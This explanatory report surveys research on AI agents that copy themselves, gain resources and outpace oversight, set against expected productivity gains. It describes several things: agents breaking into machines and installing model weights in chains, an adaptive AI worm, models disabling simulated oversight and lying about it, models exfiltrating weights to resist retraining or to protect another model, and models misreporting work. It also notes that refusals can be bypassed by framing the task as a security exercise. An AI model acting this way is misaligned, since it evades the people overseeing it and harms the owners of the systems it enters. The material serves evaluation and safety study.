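# AI agents that replicate, accumulate power and outpace human oversight: the scenarios and how they are weighed against productivity gains

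## What are the three scenarios, and what is the productivity future set against them?

An artificial intelligence (AI) agent is an AI model with tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service, that let it pursue a goal over many steps with little human input. Companies sell agents that write software, answer messages and run errands online, and expect them to make people and firms more productive. Some researchers warn that agents could copy themselves beyond anyone's control, gather money, computers and influence, or act faster than people can supervise.

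### From chatbot to agent

If a customer tells a chatbot that the price of a new television has dropped, the chatbot can explain how price matching works and draft a letter to the store. The customer still has to find the receipt, read the store's rules and send the letter. An agent carries out those steps. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a 2 December 2026 announcement about the company's personal agents, describes such a case, in which the user's general goal is to save money. The agent finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts the refund request.

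The user never spells out the steps, and if one fails, the agent has to find another way. In Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*, Silvio Savarese of the software company Salesforce calls this ability to adapt essential for an agent. A holiday planner, for instance, would have to try another airline when the best flight is full. OpenAI's television example comes from an advertisement, but the journalist Casey Newton got comparable help in a real test, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). The agent helped fill out an insurance broker's document by finding the lease, searching city websites and checking budget documents.

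No agreed line separates chatbots from agents. Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, treat agency as a matter of degree and look at four properties: how complex the goal is, how complicated and unpredictable the surroundings are, how far the system makes and revises its own plan, and whether it acts directly or only advises a person. They class a personal assistant that books flights as moderately agentic because it acts directly but needs only modest planning. A system that runs a factory would rank higher, and one that runs a company higher still.

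### What an agent consists of

The core of an agent is a model, whose weights are a file of numbers produced by training. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model. A harness, which many researchers call scaffolding, is software that gives the model a memory, tools and a loop in which to act. Toner and colleagues explain that the harness writes a prompt for the model and converts the model's output into something another program can use, such as an instruction to a web browser. The result goes back to the model, and the loop repeats until the agent reaches the goal or gets stuck. All of this takes compute, meaning computing hardware and time. According to the Japanese version of OpenAI's launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), each agent in this consumer product has its own cloud computer, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and can work around the clock.

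Developers keep the weights of most leading models on their own servers, and customers only send requests to them. An agent that runs on such a model would have to obtain the weights before it could copy itself fully. But anyone may download and run an open-weight model, so an agent could download one, add a harness and start it on another computer. The new agent would work, though it would run on a different model's weights.

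Power here means resources and influence that are useful for many goals, such as money, compute, access to systems and the authority to make decisions. Oversight is people's ability to see what an AI system does, understand it, and correct or stop it in time. The approval step in the television example is a small example of oversight, and it works only if the user reads the request before agreeing.

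### A short history

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, traces the worry about losing control of AI back to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) call for strict safety and control measures on AI systems designed to improve or replicate themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth, and for humans to choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI. In 2023 open-source projects such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI turned chatbots into agents by putting a harness around a language model, though the agents usually got stuck. That year evaluators also ran the first tests of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles without human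 help. At a workshop in May 2024, Toner and colleagues asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. By September 2026 OpenAI was selling personal agents that schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Two months earlier, other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. In December the company extended the personal agents to a cheaper subscription worldwide.

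### Three claims that could be true or false

Researchers often discuss the dangers under one heading, loss of control. Bengio and colleagues use it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. That is a description of an end state, and several quite different things could lead there. It is easier to weigh evidence against narrower claims:

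- **Replication:** agents set up working copies of agents on other computers in ways that nobody directs.
- **Power:** agents gain resources and influence that nobody meant them to have.
- **Oversight:** agents act too fast, in too great a number or too obscurely for people to correct them.

Running many copies of an agent is routine, so the replication claim needs to distinguish authorised copies from unauthorised ones. In September 2026 OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work for 88 hours on a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026). OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the result, a computer-checked proof that smooth fluid motion can break down in finite time. The company started those agents on purpose, for a task it had chosen. If an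 agent starts even one copy on another machine without permission, that copy is unauthorised, even if it does nothing harmful there. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, uses the term "rogue deployment" in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and obscures the real issues. This seems a fair complaint about headlines, but it doesn't apply to METR's definition, which depends on whether somebody knew and whether somebody gave permission. Those are facts about people, and they can be established without a theory of what goes on inside the model.

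Even authorised copies may outpace human oversight. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Tom Davenport (2026), who co-wrote a book on agents, doubts that people can keep track of more than a small group of them, perhaps fewer than ten. He offers that figure as a judgement, without measurements to support it. The mathematics run gives his concern some support. OpenAI had authorised every agent in it but, Davenport notes, could not rule out that they had accessed the data of a human researcher who was close to a solution.

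The most dramatic version of the power scenario appears in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect loss of control from public information. In it, an agent escapes its developer and accumulates compute, labour, finance, energy and physical infrastructure. One reason to expect such behaviour is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. The scenario also includes cases where people hand agents influence bit by bit, without intending to give them as much as they end up with.

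### Each without the others

An agent might copy itself to a rented server, where the copy earns nothing and goes offline when the account owner sees the bill. The agent would have replicated without gaining lasting power, and oversight would have worked, though late. METR's assessment of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 describes a similar situation, in which the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

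Power can shift from people to machines even if no AI copies itself. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a path on which machines become more competitive than people in one role after another, from economic labour to decision-making. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human participation. As that need falls away, institutions come under less pressure to look after people, and anyone who refuses to replace humans loses out to those who do. People would eventually lose the ability to shape their collective future, even if no agent had sought power or made an unauthorised copy of itself. *Signals in the Noise* mentions a more modest case, in which an authorised system begins to acquire outside resources without authorisation.

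The clearest illustration of oversight failing by itself is fictional. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, describes a bug at a large internet provider in July 2028. Agents at many companies respond by renting servers from other cloud firms, as their owners set them up to do. Agents at those firms mistake the flood of requests for a cyberattack and lock customers out. Companies fall back on their own machines, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities impose rolling blackouts. Then millions of small investors' trading agents start to exploit the market swings. Every agent does its job, and people need days to restore order. The details are invented, but the same mechanism has already appeared in financial markets during flash crashes.

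The three scenarios could also reinforce one another. An agent with money can pay for servers to hold copies of itself. Those copies weaken oversight because, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, shutting down servers stops working once a system can reliably replicate elsewhere. In the scenario in *Signals in the Noise*, researchers notice odd resource consumption and try to isolate the agent, but by then several copies are running outside. Each step has to succeed, however, and a copy that cannot pay for its compute, or that people find within hours, will not spread far.

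### What agents can do and what they tend to do

A system's capability is what it can do when told to, while its propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes propensities as how often and why AI systems use their control-undermining capabilities against their developers' preferences. The main worry about propensity is misalignment, where a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. Bad intentions can also come from people, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that loss of control could follow from a deliberate human decision to release a highly agentic system.

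Bengio and colleagues add a third condition, the environment in which people deploy the system. An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to replicate that a customer service chatbot lacks, however capable the chatbot's model is. METR sorts its evidence similarly, under means, motive and opportunity.

Much of the argument over experiments is about whether they show capability or propensity. In laboratory tests that Bengio and colleagues review, models instructed to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. This is good evidence of capability but much weaker evidence of propensity, because the instruction did much to prompt the behaviour. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, checked 19 studies for problems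 of this sort and found none whose results they could confidently apply to real deployment. They rated the overall evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. The only two studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results. The models tested dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so the grades are a poor guide to the agents of December 2026.

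Better experiments would help only up to a point. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) notes that loss of control is fully observable only after it has happened. Researchers therefore have to argue from warning signs.

### The productivity future

The hopeful expectation is that agents will remain under the direction of the people and organisations that use them, and will help them produce more. Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind told Scientific American that by taking over dull work, agents could free people for relationships, personal growth and better decisions. Small firms could get help they could not afford to hire. Large teams of agents might also advance science, as the fluid-flow proof suggests. In government, a group led by Luukas Ilves, formerly Estonia's chief information officer, imagines lawmakers setting a target for air quality and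 agents continually adjusting the detailed rules to meet it.

On this view, agents will make mistakes as other software and workers do, and the remedies will be familiar. A user whose agent books the wrong flight will trust it less next time. A company that suffers a loss can turn to contract law, liability law or its insurer. Some experts go further and consider catastrophic loss of control implausible, because they believe AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

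Either half of the claim could hold without the other, since agents could stay perfectly obedient and add little to output, or output could soar while human direction weakens. Kulveit and colleagues fear the second outcome because they think the economic gains themselves drive people out of decisions. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international safety report, told Scientific American that once agents are valuable enough, governments that discover a danger may be too late to stop them. Economists have their own reasons for distinguishing AI that assists people from AI that can replace them, and the research organisation RAND models the two as separate economies, Tool World and Agent World.

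The same abilities can make agents productive or dangerous, so nobody can settle the matter by building agents with only the good ones. An agent that can rent a server, install software on it and repair what breaks is worth paying for, but those are also steps in making an unauthorised copy. Handling money and negotiating with suppliers would be as useful to an agent gathering resources as they are to a shopkeeper. Customers buy trading agents for their speed, which also makes it impossible for anyone to check each trade.

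The dispute is largely about control, pace and institutions. Control depends on who grants an agent its access and permissions, and whether that person can take them back. Pace matters because testing and monitoring methods need time to catch up with new abilities, while competition rewards firms that deploy early. Institutions matter where no single owner can see the whole system, as in the imagined cascade of 2028, in which each company had set up its own agents sensibly but nobody was responsible for watching how they interacted. But Bengio and colleagues point out that keeping AI out of critical settings may reduce its benefits, while allowing it in widely may increase the risk if safeguards prove inadequate.

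## Can AI agents copy themselves?

The kind of self-copying that worries researchers has occurred once a second agent works on another computer without depending on the first. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests AI models, published *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues), a set of tests for this ability. *RepliBench* works backwards from that outcome to four things an agent would have to do: obtain resources, get hold of the model's weights, install them on new compute, and persist there.

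The copy needs a computer to run on, so the agent has to acquire one or find the money to rent one. A person with a bank card can rent one in a few minutes, but financial services ask new customers to prove their identity (a "know-your-customer" check), and an agent has no identity papers. The agent also needs the model's weights, which are hardest to get when the developer guards them, as with most leading models.

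Installing a copy is complicated. The model file can exceed 100 gigabytes, the new machine needs graphics processors (GPUs) with enough memory to hold the model, and several pieces of software have to work together before the copy can run. To keep the copy running, the agent needs a way to restore it and keep its own access to the machine, because the owner may notice the extra load, restart the computer or cut off access.

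If the four parts were independent, an agent that succeeded at each one 80% of the time would complete all four only about 41% of the time. An agent can therefore score well on each part and still have only a modest chance of replicating.

### Testing the parts one by one

The earliest tests deliberately used tasks that the testers considered easier than real replication, so an agent that failed them would be far from able to copy itself. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), from the organisation now called METR, describes tests of four agents built from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The 12 tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to installing a small open-weight model on a rented server. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often produced plausible plans but then got stuck on the details.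 In a test of email deception, with a consenting student as the target, one agent researched a different person with the same name.

The testers overrode refusals because they wanted to measure ability rather than inclination, and the same choice affects how to read most of the later results. When an agent wrote that it could not complete a task, a person changed the sentence to say that it would make a plan, and the agent usually carried on. Kinniment and colleagues also warned that their tests could not rule out replication by near-future agents, since a better harness or further training might make the same models more competent.

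RepliBench was much larger, with 86 tasks in 20 families and five leading models. (The text of AISI's *RepliBench* announcement gives 65 tasks and seven models, though one of its captions also gives 86.) In one task the agent had to open an account with a cloud provider, and in another it had to move a set of weights past security measures of varying strength. In the most demanding task, it had to set up copies across a network of machines, each of which then had to do the same. AISI ran everything in a closed environment and, where it could, simulated outside services such as payment processors.

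Black and colleagues concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models passed many of the component tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. It had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, or 9 of the 20 when only the hardest versions are counted. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts has about an even chance of at least one success in ten. Ten attempts may be realistic for opening an account, but much less so for smuggling weights out of a company, where one failure could alert the staff.

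The models did well where the interface was clear, as on cloud providers' websites and in cryptocurrency transactions. Some persuaded simulated people to send them money. All of them failed the identity check, and they struggled to get model weights past realistic defences or to set up a copy that would last. Some models may have failed at tasks they were able to do. AISI saw models report work they had not done, skip steps that seemed ethically dubious, or refuse after noticing that the environment was simulated.

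A model that cannot do the benchmark's component tasks probably cannot replicate, but a model that passes them all might still fail to link them together. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, updates the results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. They were strongest at obtaining money and compute and weakest at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI still thought success in real conditions was unlikely, because an agent would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

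### Whole copies on prepared machines

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai combined 32 open-weight models with the same harness and gave each system ten trials. They counted a trial as successful only if a separate copy of both the model and its harness was running on the target and answered a greeting. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The press also reported 11, but some later passages of the paper say nine, apparently left over from an earlier count. The two best systems each succeeded in seven of ten trials, and one model with only about 14 billion parameters, small enough for a good personal computer, succeeded in three.

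Across the 32 systems, the success rate had a correlation of 0.694 with the models' average score on LiveBench, a public test of general ability. Differences in that score statistically account for about 48% of the variation in success. No system with an average score of 39 or lower succeeded. This fits the view that models become able to replicate as they get better at ordinary computer work, without needing a special skill, though a correlation across so few systems cannot establish the cause.

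The experiment made two of the four parts easy. The researchers gave the agent a passkey to a second container, a lightweight virtual machine, with a GPU attached. The weights were already on the agent's machine, along with scripts for starting the model. The agent had to work out which scripts to use, move the files and install software that the researchers had deliberately left out. The experiment did test installation, but it didn't require the agent to steal guarded weights and required it to acquire hardly any resources.

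OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their own, generally stronger models failed many replication-related tasks. Pan and colleagues suspect that the companies' harnesses failed to bring out what the models could do. But the companies and the Fudan group were also partly measuring different things, so their results disagree less than they seem to. One of OpenAI's tasks, for example, required the model to build a service that checked users through the Bitcoin network, which isn't necessary for copying files between two prepared containers.

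The Fudan group also reported a copy made "without explicit instructions". A model read a notice that an upgrade would permanently shut it down, then copied itself to another machine. But the researchers had told it to maintain the system's "persistent operation" and preserve ongoing processes during the upgrade. Copying itself was one way to obey, so the trial is weak evidence that the model had any tendency of its own to replicate.

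*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark meant to put such results on a common scale. Its five tasks range from copying a program file within a folder to scheduling the program to restart itself and copying it into a neighbouring container. Eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, passed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task, or 65%. The containers had about one gigabyte of disk space by default, far too little for the weights of any leading model, so the models copied only a small program. The benchmark also doesn't cover buying compute.

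The overall SOCK score is hard to interpret, and the number of tasks each model passed is a better guide to what it could do. For each task, the benchmark multiplies terms for success, depth of replication, speed, stealth and reasoning, then applies a penalty for using too many resources. The overall score is the geometric mean of the five results, so a single result near zero pulls it down. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed every task but came last with 7.58, because it was slow and used too many resources on two of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed only two tasks and tied for first place with 52.76.

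### Breaking in first

In these experiments the agent already had permission to use the second machine. Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, California, tested agents without that permission. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agents broke into a computer, copied a model onto it and started the copy.

Most runs used two containers on an isolated network. One held the agent and a set of weights, and the other ran a small web application in which the researchers had planted a single, fairly simple security flaw. A prompt told the agent which machine to break into and to set up a working copy there, but did not identify the flaw. Nobody intervened during the run, and the harness approved every command automatically. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

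The experiment had two versions, which headlines tended to merge. Agents that ran on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied their own weights. Agents that ran on Claude and GPT did not copy themselves but installed a Qwen model instead, because the files of Claude and GPT are not publicly available (Min, 2026, *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*). In the names below, the number before the first "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

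| Model | Weights it copied | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 85 | 0% |
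| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

Leaving out refusals makes sense when measuring ability, but it changes some figures considerably. GPT-5.4, for example, refused 46 of its 82 runs. The samples are also small. With the 36 remaining runs, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4 is about 20% to 50%, while the interval for Opus 4.6 is about 65% to 90%. The improvement since Opus 4 is too large to be chance, since that model's interval ends below 20%. It is less certain that the small Qwen3.6-27B has caught up with GPT-5.4, although both have figures of 33%, because the two models used different harnesses and copied different files, and the Qwen agent could hand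 the installation to a second agent with a fresh memory.

Air and colleagues recorded how far each run got. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight, and only two of the copies worked. Opus 4.5 gained control in all 37 of its runs and transferred the weights in 32, but only six copies answered requests. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 runs and ended with 29 working copies. Almost all of the rise in the success rate from 6% to 81% therefore came from better performance at transferring and starting a large model after the break-in.

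The larger Qwen model failed in more varied ways. It gained full control in 30 of the 47 runs in which it did not refuse, and it launched the second agent in only half of those 30. The second agent sometimes could not find or transfer the model files, but the copy worked in all nine runs where the transfer succeeded. Failures at this stage usually came from full memory or a transfer that took too long, which better harnesses might fix.

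### From one copy to a chain

A copy that stops at one machine is a limited problem, so Palisade also tested whether a copy could make another. For the larger Qwen model, the researchers saved the state of a successful copy, restarted it and pointed it at a new target with a different flaw. The copy produced another working copy in 9% of these runs, and the success rate at the third step was 6%. Each rate covers only runs that started from a successful copy. Multiplying them by the 19% success rate at the first step gives about one complete chain in a thousand attempts. This estimate excludes refusals, which ended 327 of the 421 runs at the third step and would lower it further.

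The smaller Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across machines in four countries. The researchers rented the machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave the agent on the Canadian machine one prompt. It broke into the American machine, installed its own weights and harness there, and passed on the prompt. That copy did the same to the machine in Finland, and the next copy to the one in India. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports an average of about 50 minutes per hop. The researchers stopped the chain after 2 hours and 41 minutes, while the last copy was still working. This single demonstration shows that such a chain is possible but not how often one would succeed. The researchers had also chosen the machines, fitted each with a suitable GPU, planted the security flaws and arranged for the same prompt to lead each copy to the next target.

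### What security experts answered

The most common objection was that the targets were too poorly defended. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, told The Guardian that the result might look "far less scary" in a company with even a medium level of monitoring, according to Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. Air and colleagues concede much of this. Their targets had no web traffic firewalls, limits on repeated requests or intrusion detection. The targets also stored login details where real websites rarely do, and the agents did not have to find targets themselves.

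This objection rules out reading 81% as the chance of success on the open internet. Even Opus 4 broke in every time, so the break-in hardly tested the leading models, and the experiment doesn't show how they would fare against a defended network. But weak defences don't explain why Opus 4.6 produced 29 working copies and Opus 4 only two, because both models faced the same ones. Installing copies was one of the weakest parts in AISI's 2025 results, whereas Palisade's figures suggest that a leading model of early 2026 could usually do it, given a suitable machine. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026), an Anthropic study concerned mainly with household devices, likewise found that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests.

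O'Reilly also thought that sending 100 gigabytes of files through a company network at every hop would almost certainly expose the agent. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence said that a full language model is nothing like a small computer worm. He considers it infeasible at present for something as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate itself, because of the resources it needs.

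Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine at organisations that run AI models, and that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes while companies typically need ten days to detect an intrusion. The ten-day figure is a 2024 median for intrusions in general, few of which would have involved moving a file this large, so it probably overstates how long an agent would have. The point about routine transfers is stronger, because a copy needs a GPU and the organisations that own suitable GPUs often move models around. The need for a GPU also makes targets scarce. The researchers think that finding reachable, vulnerable machines with suitable GPUs is likely the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test this. In Palisade's public growth simulator, the supply of such machines never runs out.

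The size of leading models also limits what can be concluded from the Claude results. When Opus 4.6 installed a copy, the copy ran on the larger Qwen model, which succeeded in only 19% of its own first-step runs, so the second generation would be a much weaker replicator than the first. To preserve its own abilities, a Claude agent would still have to get its weights out of Anthropic's servers, which the experiment didn't test. Agents on open-weight models don't face this barrier, and the chain of four machines is direct evidence that such an agent can pass on its weights, harness and instructions intact.

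Some experts questioned how new this was. Watkins described the experiment as fairly standard intrusion tasks, and Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called it "a worm with a planner attached". Malicious programs have copied themselves for decades, but a traditional worm usually relies on attacks that its author wrote in advance. Palisade's agents met a different flaw at each step and worked out what to do from the same prompt. Casanova-Mazet sees the rate of improvement as the new element.

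### Would an agent do it unasked?

Palisade set out to test ability, The Decoder notes, and told its agents to replicate, so its results are not evidence that an agent would choose to. Up to December 2025, AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its own tests, even as models became much better at the tasks.

Other researchers have seen attempts under particular conditions. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when they controlled a cluster of machines and came under operational pressure. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Fortune (2026) describes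 a working paper from the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses in which seven models received a task that would lead to another model's shutdown. The researchers report that models copied out weights to preserve the other model without being asked.

These cases show that some circumstances can trigger copying without an instruction to copy. Because the researchers created those circumstances, the results can't be used to estimate how often they would arise in ordinary use. The models also didn't have to complete the full sequence that Palisade tested. An agent may try to copy its weights in a staged environment without having the skill to get a copy running elsewhere, or may have that skill and never try.

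A person can also supply the motive, which is why Watkins worries more about criminals using AI agents than about an agent that copies itself unprompted. The refusals in Palisade's experiment would do little to stop such a person. The larger Qwen model refused 62% of its first-step runs, but inconsistently, and describing the job as a security exercise could get around the refusals. Further training can remove them from an open-weight model.

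## Could copies keep spreading without their maker's servers, and how fast?

A company that hosts a model can stop an agent that misuses it by closing the account or refusing its requests. An agent that runs an open-weight model on a stolen computer doesn't depend on a hosting company. The developer can take the model off its website, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies, and nobody has a list of the machines that run it.

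A model's size also affects where it can run. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports estimates that some leading models have more than 5 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Such a model needs a data centre, where its developer can watch it and shut it down. An open-weight model with a few billion parameters can run on much less powerful hardware, and no company controls where it runs.

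Some criminal software that uses AI still depends on a hosted model. *New x47.c Windows Botnet Weaponizes xAI Grok, AI API Draining* (Arghire, 2026) describes a botnet, or network of hijacked computers, that uses xAI's Grok model to choose among predefined actions that keep it installed. If xAI blocked those requests, the botnet could no longer use Grok to choose those actions.

An agent can also copy itself without moving any weights. According to *Personality self-replicators*, agents such as OpenClaw consist of a few text files, an open-source framework and a model that may run somewhere else. The text files are far easier to copy than weights, but the copy relies more on outside resources. A model provider could cut it off, but only if staff can tell its requests from those of ordinary customers.

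### A worm that runs on the machines it infects

In 2017 WannaCry, a traditional worm with a prewritten attack, encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Computers with the right security patch were safe.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental worm, built at the University of Toronto, that devises a separate attack for each machine it encounters. It needs no account with an AI company because it runs an open-weight model on GPUs in the machines it has taken over. Copies on machines without a GPU send their model queries to copies that have one, so the worm can also spread to small networked devices that can't run the model.

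The model dates from 2025, fits on a single data-centre GPU, and had no extra training for the task. The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. It started from one infected machine, with no information about the network and no human help during the run. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each.

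On average the worm correctly identified the security flaw on 31.3 machines, gained administrator-level control of 23.1 and started working copies of itself on 20.4. The chain of copies averaged about five generations and reached seven in only two runs. (Guan and colleagues describe the 23.1 machines as 73.8% of the network. That is their share of the 31.3 machines with an identified flaw, and their share of all 33 is 70%. The 20.4 copies do make up 61.8% of the network.)

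The worm got this far with a mediocre model. Only 44% of its attempts gained full control of a machine. The others usually failed because the attack code contained mistakes, even when the plan was sound. But if a machine resisted one copy, another would later attack it and might try something different. Once the worm had control, it started a copy 88% of the time. For this step, the researchers had supplied ready-made tools to package and launch the worm, because the model kept making errors when it did this unaided.

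In the main runs, a shared pool of GPUs ran the model for every copy, so new copies didn't have to install the model's weights. This setup let the researchers test several networks at once, but Guan and colleagues acknowledge that it may have made the worm spread faster than it would have if it had begun with one GPU. In a separate test on machines with real GPUs attached, the worm installed its own model and started a full copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

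The network was also easy to spread through, because the researchers had planted at least one flaw in every machine and no machine had antivirus or monitoring software. But they also deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide, which a criminal would have no reason to do. The runs show that a worm can supply its own reasoning while it spreads, but they provide little evidence of how long it would survive in a company that was looking for it.

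Guan and colleagues argue that the worm has no single point of failure and would survive the loss of any subset of its machines. This seems too strong, because only five of the 33 machines counted as GPU machines, and copies on the others would depend on those five or on infected GPUs outside the network. If defenders found and disabled the five and blocked the outside connections, the remaining copies would have no model to query.

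### Fifteen television boxes

Data-centre GPUs are expensive, and their owners have good reason to guard them. Zhou and Freeman, in their Anthropic study of household devices, looked at whether a copy could run without one. They bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each. Each box has 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for the 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, so they connected the boxes and split the model across all 15.

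Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text, such as words or parts of words) a second, so a 500-token reply would take about 21 minutes. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, reports that the researchers divided and installed the model themselves. The demonstration therefore shows that cheap hardware can run a fairly capable model, but not whether an agent could get one running there.

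In a separate experiment, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model tried to install another model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on nine types of hardware, including a Mac, a PC with a gaming GPU and a small Jetson computer board. It succeeded on eight, though not reliably, and did better with notes from earlier attempts. An agent that can read an error message and try again could therefore reach a wider range of devices than an ordinary worm.

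The most ambitious test used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, with a worm already on one of them. The agent had to find the other machines, copy the worm across, get Llama 3.1 running on each and start the next generation. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. Smaller open-weight models completed individual steps but made mistakes when they had to carry out several in sequence.

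Zhou and Freeman expect models with 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate, though they call the estimate rough. A model that passes the test on a fast server might still be very slow on television boxes. If an agent had to write 50,000 tokens of commands and notes to set up one copy, it would take about a day and a half at 0.39 tokens a second. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the researchers likewise expect each copy to take a day or more.

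A smaller model would run faster but make more mistakes. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes an evening's test of a 1-billion-parameter model on a single cheap board with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model wrote about 13 tokens a second, more than 30 times as fast as the television boxes, but it also issued a command to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of three permitted devices. Saxton thought a version four times the size would probably have passed that check, but it did not fit in the board's spare memory. The test used only six prompts on one board, so it is weak evidence, but it illustrates how cheap hardware forces a choice between a model that is too weak and one that is too slow.

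### The case against the household study

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to show what its headline suggested. Nolan reports that Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, the agents had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no password. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the journalist Brandon Vigliarolo raised similar objections.

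The most damaging point, explained in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), is that GLM-5.2 directed the copying from a separate server because the imitation devices were too small to run it. The Llama model it installed on each device did not take over directing the copying. Switching off GLM-5.2's server would therefore have stopped the spread, so the test did not demonstrate a worm without a central point to shut off. GLM-5.2 also never copied its own weights.

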